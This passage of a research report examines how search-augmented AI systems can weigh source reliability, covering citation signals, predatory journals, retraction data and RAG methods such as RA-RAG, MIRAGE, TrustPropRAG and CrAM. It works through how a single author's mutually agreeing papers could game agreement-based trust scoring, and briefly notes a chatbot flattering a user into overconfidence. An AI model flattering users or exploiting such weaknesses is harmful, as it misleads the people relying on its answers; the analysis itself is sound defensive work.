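Both results can be true because citing retracted work is fairly strong evidence of a rare event. About 15.8% of the papers that were later retracted had cited retracted work, compared with 2.1% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. But only 0.041% of all the papers were later retracted, so a paper that cites retracted work still has just a 0.31% chance of retraction, or about 1 in 320. Not citing retracted work is weaker evidence, since it lowers the odds of retraction by only about 14%.

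Many flagged papers cite retracted work for good reasons. They may be criticising it, or have cited it before it was retracted. Review articles cite so many papers that some of those are likely to be retracted, but reviews are rarely retracted themselves. When Mohasel Arjomandi left out reviews, in an extra analysis done after the results were known, the share of the top 1,000 that were retracted rose to 2.2%. The study also followed papers for less than three years, and some flawed papers are never retracted, so these numbers may somewhat understate how well the signal finds bad work.

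The same signal would be far more useful where the problem is common. If half of the papers in a collection were bad, a likelihood ratio of 7.6 would raise the probability that a flagged paper is bad from 50% to 88%. A system that uses citation patterns to find empty frameworks therefore needs to estimate how common they are among the documents it is searching. Nobody seems to have measured this for searches on coined terms like "tessic drift". The rate is probably much higher than the retraction rate in biomedicine, so a threshold that works for such searches could do badly across all of science.

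### Innocent reasons for dense self-citation

Researchers in a small field have few people to cite. If two groups of equal size produce all the work on a subject and cite it without favouritism, about half of each group's references on that subject will be to its own papers. With ten such groups, the share would be about 10%.

*On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals* (Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 85.71% of the citations to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America came from the journal itself. The researchers attribute this to its specialised subject. Their data may also have inflated the figure, because they used a computer science database that probably left out many of the other journals that publish on acoustics.

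Long research programmes have a similar effect. A team that has run the same detector for twenty years has to cite its own papers on how the detector works and how the team calibrated it. Each new result may need ten such references, even if dozens of other laboratories use the data.

New notation also creates self-citations, because authors must tell readers where they defined their terms. H's authors may cite their first paper in all nine later ones for this reason, which would account for 9 of their 30 internal references. The same is true of F, so a system should not penalize either framework for references that only point to a definition. References that support a claim of evidence, such as F's citations of its own simulation, reveal more about self-promotion than the overall share of 40%.

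### What comparison within a field corrects

Fields differ in how many references a paper usually has and how often authors cite themselves, so a fixed limit would be unfair to some of them. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026) dealt with this in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* by comparing 9,431 pairs of similar authors. In each pair, one author published mostly in little-cited journals and the other mostly in influential ones. Both worked in the same broad subject area and had a similar h-index for recent work, a measure that combines the number of papers with how often they are cited.

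| Average rate | Authors in little-cited journals | Authors in influential journals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | 2.78% | 1.07% |
| Citation of co-authors | 0.40% | 0.06% |
| Reciprocity | 0.42% | 0.09% |

Because the study matched authors by productivity and broad subject area, such as medicine or the humanities, neither can explain these gaps. But it used only five subject areas, and one covered all the physical sciences. An author in a tiny branch of soil science could therefore be matched with a particle physicist, who has thousands more colleagues to cite.

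Flagging authors for extreme citation patterns could catch specialists in small fields. Spanakis and colleagues identified 277 authors with such patterns, 93.5% of whom published mainly in little-cited journals. The ten most extreme included several who wrote for small regional journals on subjects such as Korean soil science and plant classification. These authors may be trading citations, or they may be among the few people who study the subject in their language. Spanakis and colleagues acknowledge that telling a cartel from a highly specialised group is a matter of probability.

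A narrower comparison would help, but it can be too narrow. If a system compared F only with other papers on tessic drift, F would look normal, because F is the whole field. A better comparison would be with other new physics theories of about the same age and size, including some that later gained acceptance and some that failed.

A framework's age matters because its citation pattern should change if other people take it up. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) found that as a lasting field develops, its separate groups of co-authors join into one large network, apparently once they share questions and methods. H may be at an early stage of this process, while F still has a single author after thirty papers.

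The result can also depend on the database. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found that researchers on complex networks and population dynamics formed one dense network in arXiv's records but only separate groups in Web of Science, a commercial database with fewer papers on the topic. A topic involving phase transitions, an ordinary subject in physics, had about 60 papers and no large network in either database. Missing reference lists can hide self-citation. In Mohasel Arjomandi's test of CIDRE, seven journals that Clarivate had suspended for excessive self-citation had a self-citation rate of zero in the open data because their publishers had not supplied the references. Before a system relies on the number of outside groups that cite F or H, it should check how many of the relevant papers and reference lists its database contains.

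## What journals, repositories and retraction notices tell a system

A database may lack a paper's reference list, but it nearly always records where the paper appeared. The venue is evidence about the paper only if the people who run it would have turned a bad one away. As a likelihood ratio,

L = P(accepted | the paper is sound) / P(accepted | the paper is unsound)

A venue that accepts everything accepts sound and unsound papers at the same rate, a ratio of 1, so publication there should not change a system's estimate of whether a paper is sound. A hypothetical journal that accepts 40% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones has a ratio of 8.

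### What each kind of venue checks

| Venue | Checks before publication | What publication there shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open repository, such as Zenodo | No scientific review | The document exists |
| Moderated preprint server, such as arXiv | Volunteer specialists look at subject, form and interest to the field | The document looks like research |
| Journal with real peer review | Outside specialists look for errors, and an editor can reject the paper | A few specialists found no fatal flaw |
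| Predatory journal | Little or nothing, whatever the website promises | Somebody submitted the paper and probably paid |
| Fringe journal reviewed only by supporters | People who already accept the theory look for mistakes within it | The paper fits the theory |

Zenodo gives each record a DOI, a permanent identifier that shows that a document exists and where to find it, but not that anyone checked it. F's 26 repository papers can each have a DOI, and a system that treated a DOI as a mark of scholarship would count all 26 in F's favor.

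arXiv's moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, but they do not carry out peer review. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth checks of quality.

Reviewers at an ordinary journal go further, though they rarely repeat an experiment. Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Suppose an author tries ten journals like the one in the example, and each decides independently. An unsound paper then has a 40% chance of being accepted somewhere (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a sound one has a 99% chance. The sound paper is now only about 2.5 times as likely to be accepted, down from 8 times at a single journal, and readers don't see the rejections.

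One paper argued that nobody had yet proved that HIV causes AIDS. The Journal of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndromes rejected it after peer review, but Medical Hypotheses accepted it in 2009. Medical Hypotheses had no conventional peer review at the time, and its founding editor had chosen papers that were plausible and interesting, whether or not they were true. The publisher, Elsevier, withdrew the paper and brought in outside reviewers the following year. Medical Hypotheses was open about its policy, so it was not a predatory journal. But the medical index Medline covered it alongside ordinary journals until 2022, so a system that relied on indexing would not have distinguished it from them.

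A journal run by a theory's supporters can follow every step of peer review honestly. Its reviewers may catch a wrong sign in an equation, but they won't ask whether tessic drift exists, so acceptance is hardly any evidence that it does. That is why Wikipedia's editors use such journals only to show what a group believes. A system could check whether a journal's editors and authors are the same few people.

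### Predatory journals and blacklists

In the 2019 Nature article *Predatory journals: no definition, no defence*, Agnes Grudniewicz and colleagues argued that institutions could not protect researchers from predatory journals without a shared definition. They offered one that scholars and publishers from ten countries had agreed on. It describes predatory journals and publishers as putting self-interest ahead of scholarship and giving false or misleading information, departing from good editorial practice, lacking transparency, or soliciting papers aggressively and indiscriminately. The group left out the quality of peer review because outsiders can seldom assess it. This makes the definition easier to apply but omits the information that would be most useful to a search system.

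A well-known test suggests how poor peer review can be. *Preserving the Open Access Benefits* describes how a journalist sent a seriously flawed, made-up article to 304 open-access journals in 2013. The article was accepted by 157 journals, and only 36 of the 304 produced reviews that recognised its problems. The sample included journals from an approved list as well as suspected predatory ones, so the choice of bad journals doesn't fully explain the result.

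Jeffrey Beall, a librarian, compiled the best-known blacklist. *An open automation system for predatory journal detection* lists some of his criteria, such as accepting articles outside the journal's stated field, promising rapid review, and charging very high fees without guaranteeing reasonable editorial services. Beall stopped updating his list in 2017, but others have kept copies.

Even a well-maintained blacklist cannot include a new journal until somebody notices it. A journal is also either on the list or not, whereas publishers misbehave in different ways and to different degrees. For this reason, Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, treats predatory status as a spectrum. Florath also cites research that found a few journals on both a blacklist and a list of approved journals.

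A search that excludes blacklisted journals would still pick up their claims. According to *Medical articles in questionable journals are less impactful* (2022), other researchers still cite articles from these journals extensively, and a citation in a respectable journal can make a badly reviewed claim look legitimate.

### Automated detectors

In *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (2025), Han Zhuang, Lizhen Liang and Daniel Acuna trained a model to judge new journals without relying on a list. It uses the design and content of journals' websites and data about the articles they have published. The model flagged more than 1,400 of about 15,200 open-access journals. The researchers estimated that around 350 of those flagged, or 24%, were probably legitimate, leaving more than 1,000 suspects. Raising the threshold for a flag would produce fewer false alarms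 but miss more bad journals. The model misjudged some small scholarly societies with little online presence, and the researchers stress that an expert should review each flag.

A website's appearance may also become less useful for identifying predatory journals. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* points out that poor language and crude websites used to be signs of such journals, but generative AI can now produce a polished site with convincing policy documents.

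*Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026), a tool presented in January 2026, combines existing sources. It first looks a journal up in curated lists, including Beall's archive and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which lists more than 22,000 approved journals. If no list covers the journal, the tool checks its publication record. It treats publishing more than 1,000 papers a year or averaging fewer than 0.5 citations per paper as a warning sign, along with missing abstracts and reference lists. The tool shows what each source contributed and where the sources conflict.

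Aletheia-Probe returns "unknown" when it has too little evidence to classify a journal. Its sources cover English-language and Western journals best, so a sound regional journal in Portuguese or Arabic is more likely to get this result. A system should not treat "unknown" as a mild form of "predatory". A "legitimate" verdict is also limited, because the tool does not assess a journal's peer review or the quality of any article.

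### Predatory citations in arXiv papers

In November 2026 Florath reported the results of using the tool to check the bibliographies of arXiv papers from 2025. The study covered 167,727 submissions, about 59% of the year's total, whose authors had supplied their references in the standard BibTeX format. Many of these files contained far more entries than the paper cited. One had 113,114 because its author had attached an entire reference database. Florath therefore searched each paper's text for citation commands and kept only the cited entries, which reduced the total from 113 million to 8.7 million.

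The tool checked each journal or conference against 22 sources: nine lists of predatory venues, eight lists of legitimate ones, three databases that it used to analyse publication patterns, and two sources that did not count as votes. It classed a venue as predatory if at least one predatory list included it and the predatory votes, weighted by confidence, outweighed the legitimate ones.

By this rule, 2,197 citations went to predatory venues, or 0.051% of the 4.3 million citations that the tool matched confidently. Among submissions, 1.15% cited at least one such venue. The rate is low, but the count depends heavily on the rule and the lists.

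| Rule | Citations counted as predatory |
|---|---|
| The tool's verdict | 2,197 |
| The same, without Algeria's national list | 1,834 |
| The same, without Scopus, a database of established journals | 2,680 |
| A match on any one predatory list | 5,911 |
| The tool's verdict with three more sources added | 6,478 |
| At least two predatory votes | 13,396 |
| At least as many predatory votes as legitimate ones | 156,767 |

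Requiring two predatory votes is less strict than the tool's own rule and gives six times as many citations, because it ignores opposing votes.

Florath also removed each list's vote in turn and checked whether the other sources still led to a predatory verdict. They did for 98% of the best-supported list's matches, 64% of Beall's, 20% of Algeria's and none of the matches from three small lists. These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the other sources could be wrong or share the same gaps.

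Algeria's list matched 4,125 of the 5,911 citations that matched any predatory list. Of those, 1,719 were to the Journal of Scientific Computing, a genuine journal, but the list's entry appears to refer to a fake journal that had copied its name. Florath compared journals' ISSNs, the serial numbers that identify periodicals, and found that 19.6% of the tool's first set of predatory verdicts rested on evidence about a different venue. Half of the citations could not be checked this way because they gave no ISSN. The published count of 2,197 includes the corrections, but a search system that matched journals by name alone would make the same mistakes.

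The tool may also miss predatory journals. Its "legitimate" label mostly means that a database indexes the journal, which makes the journal easy to find but doesn't guarantee good editing. DOAJ has removed many journals for failing to meet its standards. Florath checked the removed journals that no predatory list named, and the tool still called 67% of them legitimate. Of all the citations in the study, 26% ended up as "unknown". If 1% of those were predatory, the predatory total would be 11 times as high.

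### What models know about retractions

A retraction notice records a check made after publication. It is much stronger evidence against a paper than a citation to someone else's retracted work, which turned out to be a poor way to screen papers. The reason for the retraction still matters, because a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism even if its results are correct.

The absence of a retraction is weak evidence in a paper's favor, especially at a bad journal. Florath cites a count in which only 46 of 1,511 journals on Beall's list had retracted anything by 2022. A journal that never corrects its papers will have no retractions, however flawed the papers are. F's four papers in a doubtful journal could stay there indefinitely, whatever anyone discovered about tessic drift.

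Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three open-weight models could identify retracted articles without searching. The April test used 161 articles that had attracted a lot of public attention and that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data ran to mid-2024 or later, so it had a good chance of including news of the retractions. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when a model was right about the retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

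On a separate set of articles still in good standing, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times. Overall, the three models reported 15% of retracted articles as retracted, compared with about 0.06% of the others, a likelihood ratio of roughly 260. If one paper in a thousand has been retracted, a "yes" from a model raises the probability of retraction from 0.1% to about 21%. A "no" lowers it only to about 0.085%, so it offers almost no reassurance. A "yes" would probably also be weaker evidence for less famous papers.

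Asking these models to find errors did not work either. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether published articles contained clear errors of method, it flagged 97 to 100% of the articles in each of eight journals. A test that flags nearly every paper cannot separate F from H, though newer models would probably be more discriminating.

Training data may be part of the explanation. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models, and found about 12,200. In a sample of 145 papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did the reading for the study, with very little human checking. Gracia also compared a legal model with its base model and found no sign that the legal model had picked up a preference for uncorrected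 text from its training data. The link between a collection's contents and a model's answers therefore remains unproven.

Researchers overlook retractions as well. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Yet OpenAlex, the open database that supplied the citations, marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so a search system could have looked up nearly all of these retractions there.

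Another of Gracia's experiments suggests that a label would help. It presented five models with passages from European Union laws, each in its original form beside the EU's later correction, and the models had to choose the one that applied. Without labels they chose correctly 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99 to 100% of the time. These labels all but stated the answer, but a retraction label would too. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system cannot give retracted work less weight if the retraction status never reaches it.

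A search-augmented model can look up each paper's DOI in a retraction database and put the result next to the passage. DOIs are useful for this, though having one is not evidence of a paper's quality. The lookup can still miss a retraction if the search returns a preprint or an archived copy with a different identifier. It would find nothing for most of F's papers, because no journal published them and so none can retract them.

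### How arXiv and LessWrong have responded to AI-written submissions

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second figure led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its limit of two papers a month. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with them individually. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

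Gault (2026) describes how arXiv tightened its rules before introducing one-year suspensions for unchecked AI output in May 2026. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's work by days or weeks.

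The measures have critics. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to how much time volunteers have, and that even rejected submissions count towards it. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale.

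F's author would need 15 months to submit thirty papers at two a month, assuming an established author endorsed them. H's two authors could submit their eight preprints in two months by taking turns. The limit would slow F down without anyone having to judge tessic drift, but F's author could still use an open repository. The rules may improve arXiv's collection while pushing some frameworks to less moderated sites.

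LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, publishes its reasons for rejecting posts. In one rejected post, a new user summarised a proposed AI architecture and linked to the full paper on Zenodo. The forum gave three reasons for rejecting it. The forum does not accept work that relies heavily on a language model. Posts by new users that mostly link to papers in open repositories have usually been "crackpot-esque material, or AI-generated speculation". The writing also seemed to come from someone whom a chatbot had flattered into overconfidence.

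The second reason is a judgment about probabilities, based on what similar posts have turned out to be. It saves moderators from evaluating every theory, but H's authors could receive the same notice, since they are outsiders with eight preprints. A search system should treat such a rejection as weak evidence about the theory itself. It should also keep the notice attached to the post, because a system that divides pages into short passages could otherwise retrieve the user's claims without the forum's reasons for rejecting them.

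### Venue signals for F and H

Of the documents setting out each framework, 26 of F's 30 (87%) and 8 of H's 10 (80%) have had no peer review. F's other four papers are in a doubtful journal. Of H's other two, one is in a doubtful journal and one is in an ordinary reviewed journal.

Suppose a system scores each document by venue, giving 0.2 for no peer review, 0.1 for a doubtful journal and 0.8 for an ordinary reviewed one (the scores are invented). Framework F's documents would average 0.19 and framework H's 0.25, but H's would also average 0.19 without its one reviewed paper. Aletheia-Probe would not separate the two much better, because it does not assess preprints and would return no result for most of either framework's documents.

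Publication in a doubtful journal should not count heavily against H's paper. Florath cites research showing that most authors in predatory biomedical journals are young researchers from developing countries, who may have little experience choosing a journal. If the journal accepts everything, the paper is unreviewed, and a system should treat it like a preprint.

Averaging also hides which claims the reviewers read. Their approval of one H paper covers the claims in that paper, not those in the other nine. If that paper contains only the theory's mathematics, for example, its acceptance is no evidence that the prediction came true. A system should give credit for peer review only to the claims that were reviewed.

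Even then, the venue is weaker evidence than the experiment. With the invented figures used here, acceptance by an ordinary journal has a likelihood ratio of 8, or about 2.5 if the authors tried ten journals, while a successful risky prediction has a ratio of 90. If the laboratory that tested H posted its results as a preprint, a system that skipped everything without peer review would discard the best evidence about H.

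## Building source reliability into retrieval

A search-augmented model handles a document at several stages before it answers, and a system can discount the document at each one. It can move the document down the search results, give it less weight in a vote among documents, drop it for disagreeing with the others, make the model attend to it less, or tell the model where it came from. Several of these methods use a reliability prior, a trust score that the designer assigns to a source before looking at its particular claim. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on isolated false facts planted among true ones, so we have to infer from the formulas how they would treat a framework like F.

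### Reranking by source type

The simplest method changes only the order of the search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score each document as

score = similarity to the question × reliability prior

The prior depends on the type of source. It is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. These values are the researchers' own judgments. The system picks 15 candidates by similarity alone, reranks them, and keeps the top five.

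The test used ten questions and only 120 health documents, ten of them written to mislead. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, even though all ten carried labels with low priors. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. The researchers call the results exploratory.

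The table applies the formula to some invented documents, with a prior of 0.3 for anything unreviewed.

| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review article on the established measurements | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| F paper in a repository | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| H preprint | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| F paper in the doubtful journal, labelled "peer-reviewed" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

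The prior ranks the review above F's repository paper, as would any value below about 0.74. But it cannot distinguish between F and H. F's paper still ranks slightly above H's preprint because its wording is closer to the question.

If the system accepts the doubtful journal's description of itself, F ranks first, as the last row shows. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested misleading documents with falsely respectable labels and found them harder to suppress.

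If a user asks about tessic drift by name, all 15 candidates may be F's, so multiplying every score by 0.3 leaves the order unchanged.

An optional step makes things slightly worse. To each document's prior, it adds a tenth of the priors of the three nearest neighbours, weighted by their similarity, and caps the total at 1. If an F paper's neighbours are three other F papers with a similarity of 0.9, its prior rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.381, a gain of 27%. The cap limits the review article's gain to 5%.

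### Voting across sources

Hwang and colleagues criticised basic retrieval for ignoring reliability and proposed reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG). The model answers the question once for each source, using only that source's documents. The method then adds up the weights of the sources that gave each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

The method leaves the designer to decide what counts as a source, such as a website, a social media account or a person, and the result depends on that choice. If the designer treats every document as a source, F's thirty papers at 0.3 each have a total weight of 9 and outweigh five review articles at 0.95 each, which total 4.75. The weight of each F paper would have to fall below 0.16 for the review articles to outweigh them. If the designer merges F's papers into one source, F has a weight of 0.3.

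RA-RAG does not need hand-set weights, because it estimates reliability from agreement:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Answer a set of test questions by weighted vote.
3. For each source, calculate the share of its answers that matched the winning answers, ignoring questions it could not answer.
4. Set its new weight to N × share − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

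Agreement among F's papers can therefore inflate F's estimated reliability. Suppose the system treats F's thirty papers and the five reviews as 35 sources, and F and the reviews disagree on every test question. F wins the first vote by 30 to 5. Each F paper then has a share of 100% and a weight of 34, while each review has a share of zero and a weight of −1, so F wins the second vote too.

Merging F reverses this result, because the five reviews outvote a single source. Merging does not help with questions that name tessic drift. The reviews never mention the term, so the model answers "I don't know" for each of them, and RA-RAG skips those answers. That leaves F with the only vote, so it always matches the winning answer and gets a perfect score.

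The published tests did not include this kind of collusion. In one test, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources, some of which were right 90% of the time and others only 10%. With five bad sources out of nine, RA-RAG answered 67% of questions correctly, compared with 56% for an unweighted vote and 41% for ordinary retrieval. It could overcome an unreliable majority because each bad source's errors were drawn at random from nine wrong answers. The bad sources therefore seldom agreed with each other, whereas F's papers always do.

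RA-RAG also did well on some real sources. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, close to the 16.5% of the politician's claims that fact-checkers had rated true. But news reports cover politicians' claims extensively, and the researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to cross-check against.

After the weights are set, RA-RAG saves time by checking sources in order of reliability and stopping once four have returned an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Stopping early would also keep F out of the vote whenever four more reliable sources returned an answer.

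### Filters that look for agreement

Other methods use agreement among documents to filter or score them before the model writes its answer. Several rely on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model that classifies one text as supporting another, contradicting it, or neither. Because F's papers support one another, such a filter could keep them and remove the reviews.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a filter that has the language model answer the question from each retrieved document alone. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares every pair of answers and marks a contradiction if it assigns one a probability above 50%. The filter looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, taking search rank into account. If a search returns seven F papers and three reviews that contradict them, the largest such set is the seven F papers.

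Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score credibility without an NLI model. They represent documents as lists of numbers, as dense retrieval does, and assume that the truth lies near the middle of the group. For any three documents i, j and k, the estimated distance from i to the truth is

½ (d_ij + d_ik − d_jk)

where d is the squared distance between two documents. A document's credibility is 1 divided by this estimate. Suppose two F papers are 1 apart and a review is 4 from each of them. The estimate is ½(1 + 4 − 4) = 0.5 for an F paper and ½(4 + 4 − 1) = 3.5 for the review, so the F paper gets seven times the credibility.

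Adila and colleagues warn that this can happen when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but they consider such cases rare. They may be rare across all searches, but when the search is for a coined term, one author is likely to supply most of the retrieved documents.

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on where the documents come from. It splits the retrieved passages into single-sentence claims and uses an NLI model to link claims from different passages that support or contradict each other. It also searches for counter-evidence to the leading claims. It then removes claims that fit badly with the rest and tests whether contradictions are a small enough share of the remaining links and whether the remaining claims come from enough different web domains. If either test fails, the language model ignores the search results and answers from memory.

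The researchers tested MIRAGE on passages that a language model had altered to contain errors. When half of the passages were altered, GPT-4o-mini's average score for factual accuracy was 53.9 with ordinary retrieval and 83.4 with MIRAGE. When all were altered, the scores were 39.9 and 78.0. The second improvement came mainly from blocking the search results, since the model scored 75.9 with no retrieval. Removing the domain check lowered MIRAGE's score by 26.5% when all passages were altered, more than removing any other single component.

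F would easily pass the contradiction test. MIRAGE treats each passage as a separate source when it counts support, so F's papers could also count as support for one another. The domain test is harder for F, because its papers appear on only two sites, a repository and a journal. If the threshold were three, MIRAGE would block F, but its author could pass the test by also posting the theory on a blog. H, with a preprint server and two journals, would just pass. The number of domains is a poor reason to treat the two frameworks differently, because a domain only shows where a paper was published. A dozen unconnected laboratories that all post on arXiv would count as one domain. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

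TrustPropRAG, which Li and Chen (2026) present in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses human ratings as well as agreement. It gives each document i a trust score tᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the scores that minimise the sum of three kinds of penalty:

- (tᵢ − tⱼ)² for each pair of documents that support each other or share a source
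- (tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² for each pair that contradict each other
- (tᵢ − yᵢ)² for each document that a person has rated, where yᵢ is near 1 for "reliable" and near 0 for "unreliable"

The full formula also weights each pair by the NLI model's confidence.

The first two penalties show why agreement alone cannot determine which documents to trust. If F's papers all support one another and contradict the reviews, there is no penalty for giving F a score of 1 and the reviews 0, or for doing the reverse. Without ratings, the outcome depends on the starting scores, and TrustPropRAG starts by favoring documents with many supporters, which here means F. A single rating can decide the outcome. If someone marks one review as reliable, the lowest total penalty comes from trusting all the reviews and none of F. If someone, perhaps an author, instead gives one of F's papers a thumbs-up, the opposite happens.

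In the tests, simulated ratings covered 30% of the documents. The share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% with ordinary retrieval to 77–96%. In one comparison, using the ratings without spreading them to related documents raised the share from 51% to 62%, and the full method raised it to 92%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because two of the three datasets had no information about sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups and kept true and false documents in separate ones. When they removed the source links, the full method's figure fell from 92% to 79%.

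MIRAGE and TrustPropRAG both do better than relying on agreement alone because they use information from outside the documents' content. For F, the useful outside information would be an independent test, which neither method specifically looks for.

### Lowering the model's attention

A system can also pass every document to the model but limit the influence of the doubtful ones. As a language model writes, components called attention heads control how much it draws on each part of its input. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the attention that some of these heads give to documents with low credibility.

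CrAM first selects which attention heads to adjust. The researchers show the model a false document among true ones and measure the probability that it gives the false answer. They then make one head ignore the false document and measure again. CrAM adjusts the heads for which this lowers the probability most, averaged over 100 questions. The selection matters because adjusting every head in Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 64.4% to 51.5%.

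The table shows how the same model did on those questions when given four Wikipedia passages. Every row but the first adds one fake passage. The credibility scores came from an older GPT model.

| Treatment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No fake passage | 64.3% |
| Fake passage, no credibility scores | 36.8% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring passages removed | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 62.2% |

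CrAM, which discounts unreliable documents, beat removing them by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and two sets of questions. This gives some support to discounting, since a scorer that makes mistakes will sometimes exclude a good passage. However, the fake documents may have made the task easier. Some of them mentioned the correct answer in order to deny it, and Deng and colleagues suspect that the model got the answer from them.

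CrAM rescales the scores within each search so that the lowest-scoring document gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If a search returns an F paper and an H preprint at 0.3 and a review at 0.95, the adjusted heads give F and H no attention. If it returns only F papers, with one at 0.31 and the rest at 0.30, the one at 0.31 gets full attention. CrAM also needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a closed model could not use it.

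### Telling the model about its sources

The CONFACT dataset can be used to compare, on the same questions, ways of discounting unreliable sources at different stages. Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 claims, each with some web search results that supported it and others that refuted it. They tried three ways of using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check: removing pages from unreliable sites, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score when ranking, and placing a written description of the source beside each passage.

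| Use of source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove unreliable sites | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

The scores are macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally. This matters because about 80% of the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would be about 80% accurate. Ranking the four options by the accuracy of a third model, Qwen-2, gave the same order.

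Ranking sources partly by credibility made the answers worse. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible source may not contain the most useful evidence, and that turning a source's description into a number loses information. Giving the models the descriptions themselves improved the answers, but only by about two points. Asking the models to reason step by step also helped, with or without the descriptions.

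These models are a few generations old, and current ones probably make better use of a description. A description is also the only discount so far that could easily separate F from H. A prior of 0.3 would be the same for both, but a description can include the fact that an outside laboratory has tested one of H's predictions.

But someone has to write an accurate description. Media Bias/Fact Check rates news sites, so it would have no entry for F or H. When Ge and colleagues used a language model to describe unrated sites, the results were no better overall than with the expert ratings alone.

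### Curated collections and open search

An institution can avoid much of this work by searching only a collection it has already checked. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with open web search in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A public information service at the University of Iceland answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

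Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged curated sources much less often, and only for being out of date. But web search answered the question far more often. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they missed recent events, and the model's answers usually noted when material was missing. The gap would have been smaller with an up-to-date collection.

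The writing quality and relevance of a web answer did not predict whether its sources were sound. Instructions to the model had little effect on which sources it chose. When the researchers put a list of trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. Designers who want a source policy to hold should therefore enforce it in the search software.

A curated physics collection would contain neither F nor H's eight preprints. It would protect users from F, but someone who asked about H would probably learn nothing about the laboratory's result.

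### A sequence for combining the methods

The steps below combine these methods with the earlier findings on independence and citations. Nobody has tested the steps together.

1. **Group documents by origin.** The system uses authors and data to put F's thirty papers in one group and H's ten in another. The laboratory that tested H gets its own group.
2. **Score independence.** The system estimates the effective number of sources in each group, which is about 1.1 for F. Citation measures can help it find ties between groups, such as the shared journal behind all of F's outside citations.
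3. **Look for outside checks.** The system searches again without the coined term, using ordinary words for the phenomenon and for the measurements that the theory would affect. It also looks for papers that test the theory's predictions, and checks for retractions.
4. **Weight the evidence.** Each group gets roughly one vote, and a test by outsiders counts for more than the place of publication. The model receives a short description of each group along with the passages.

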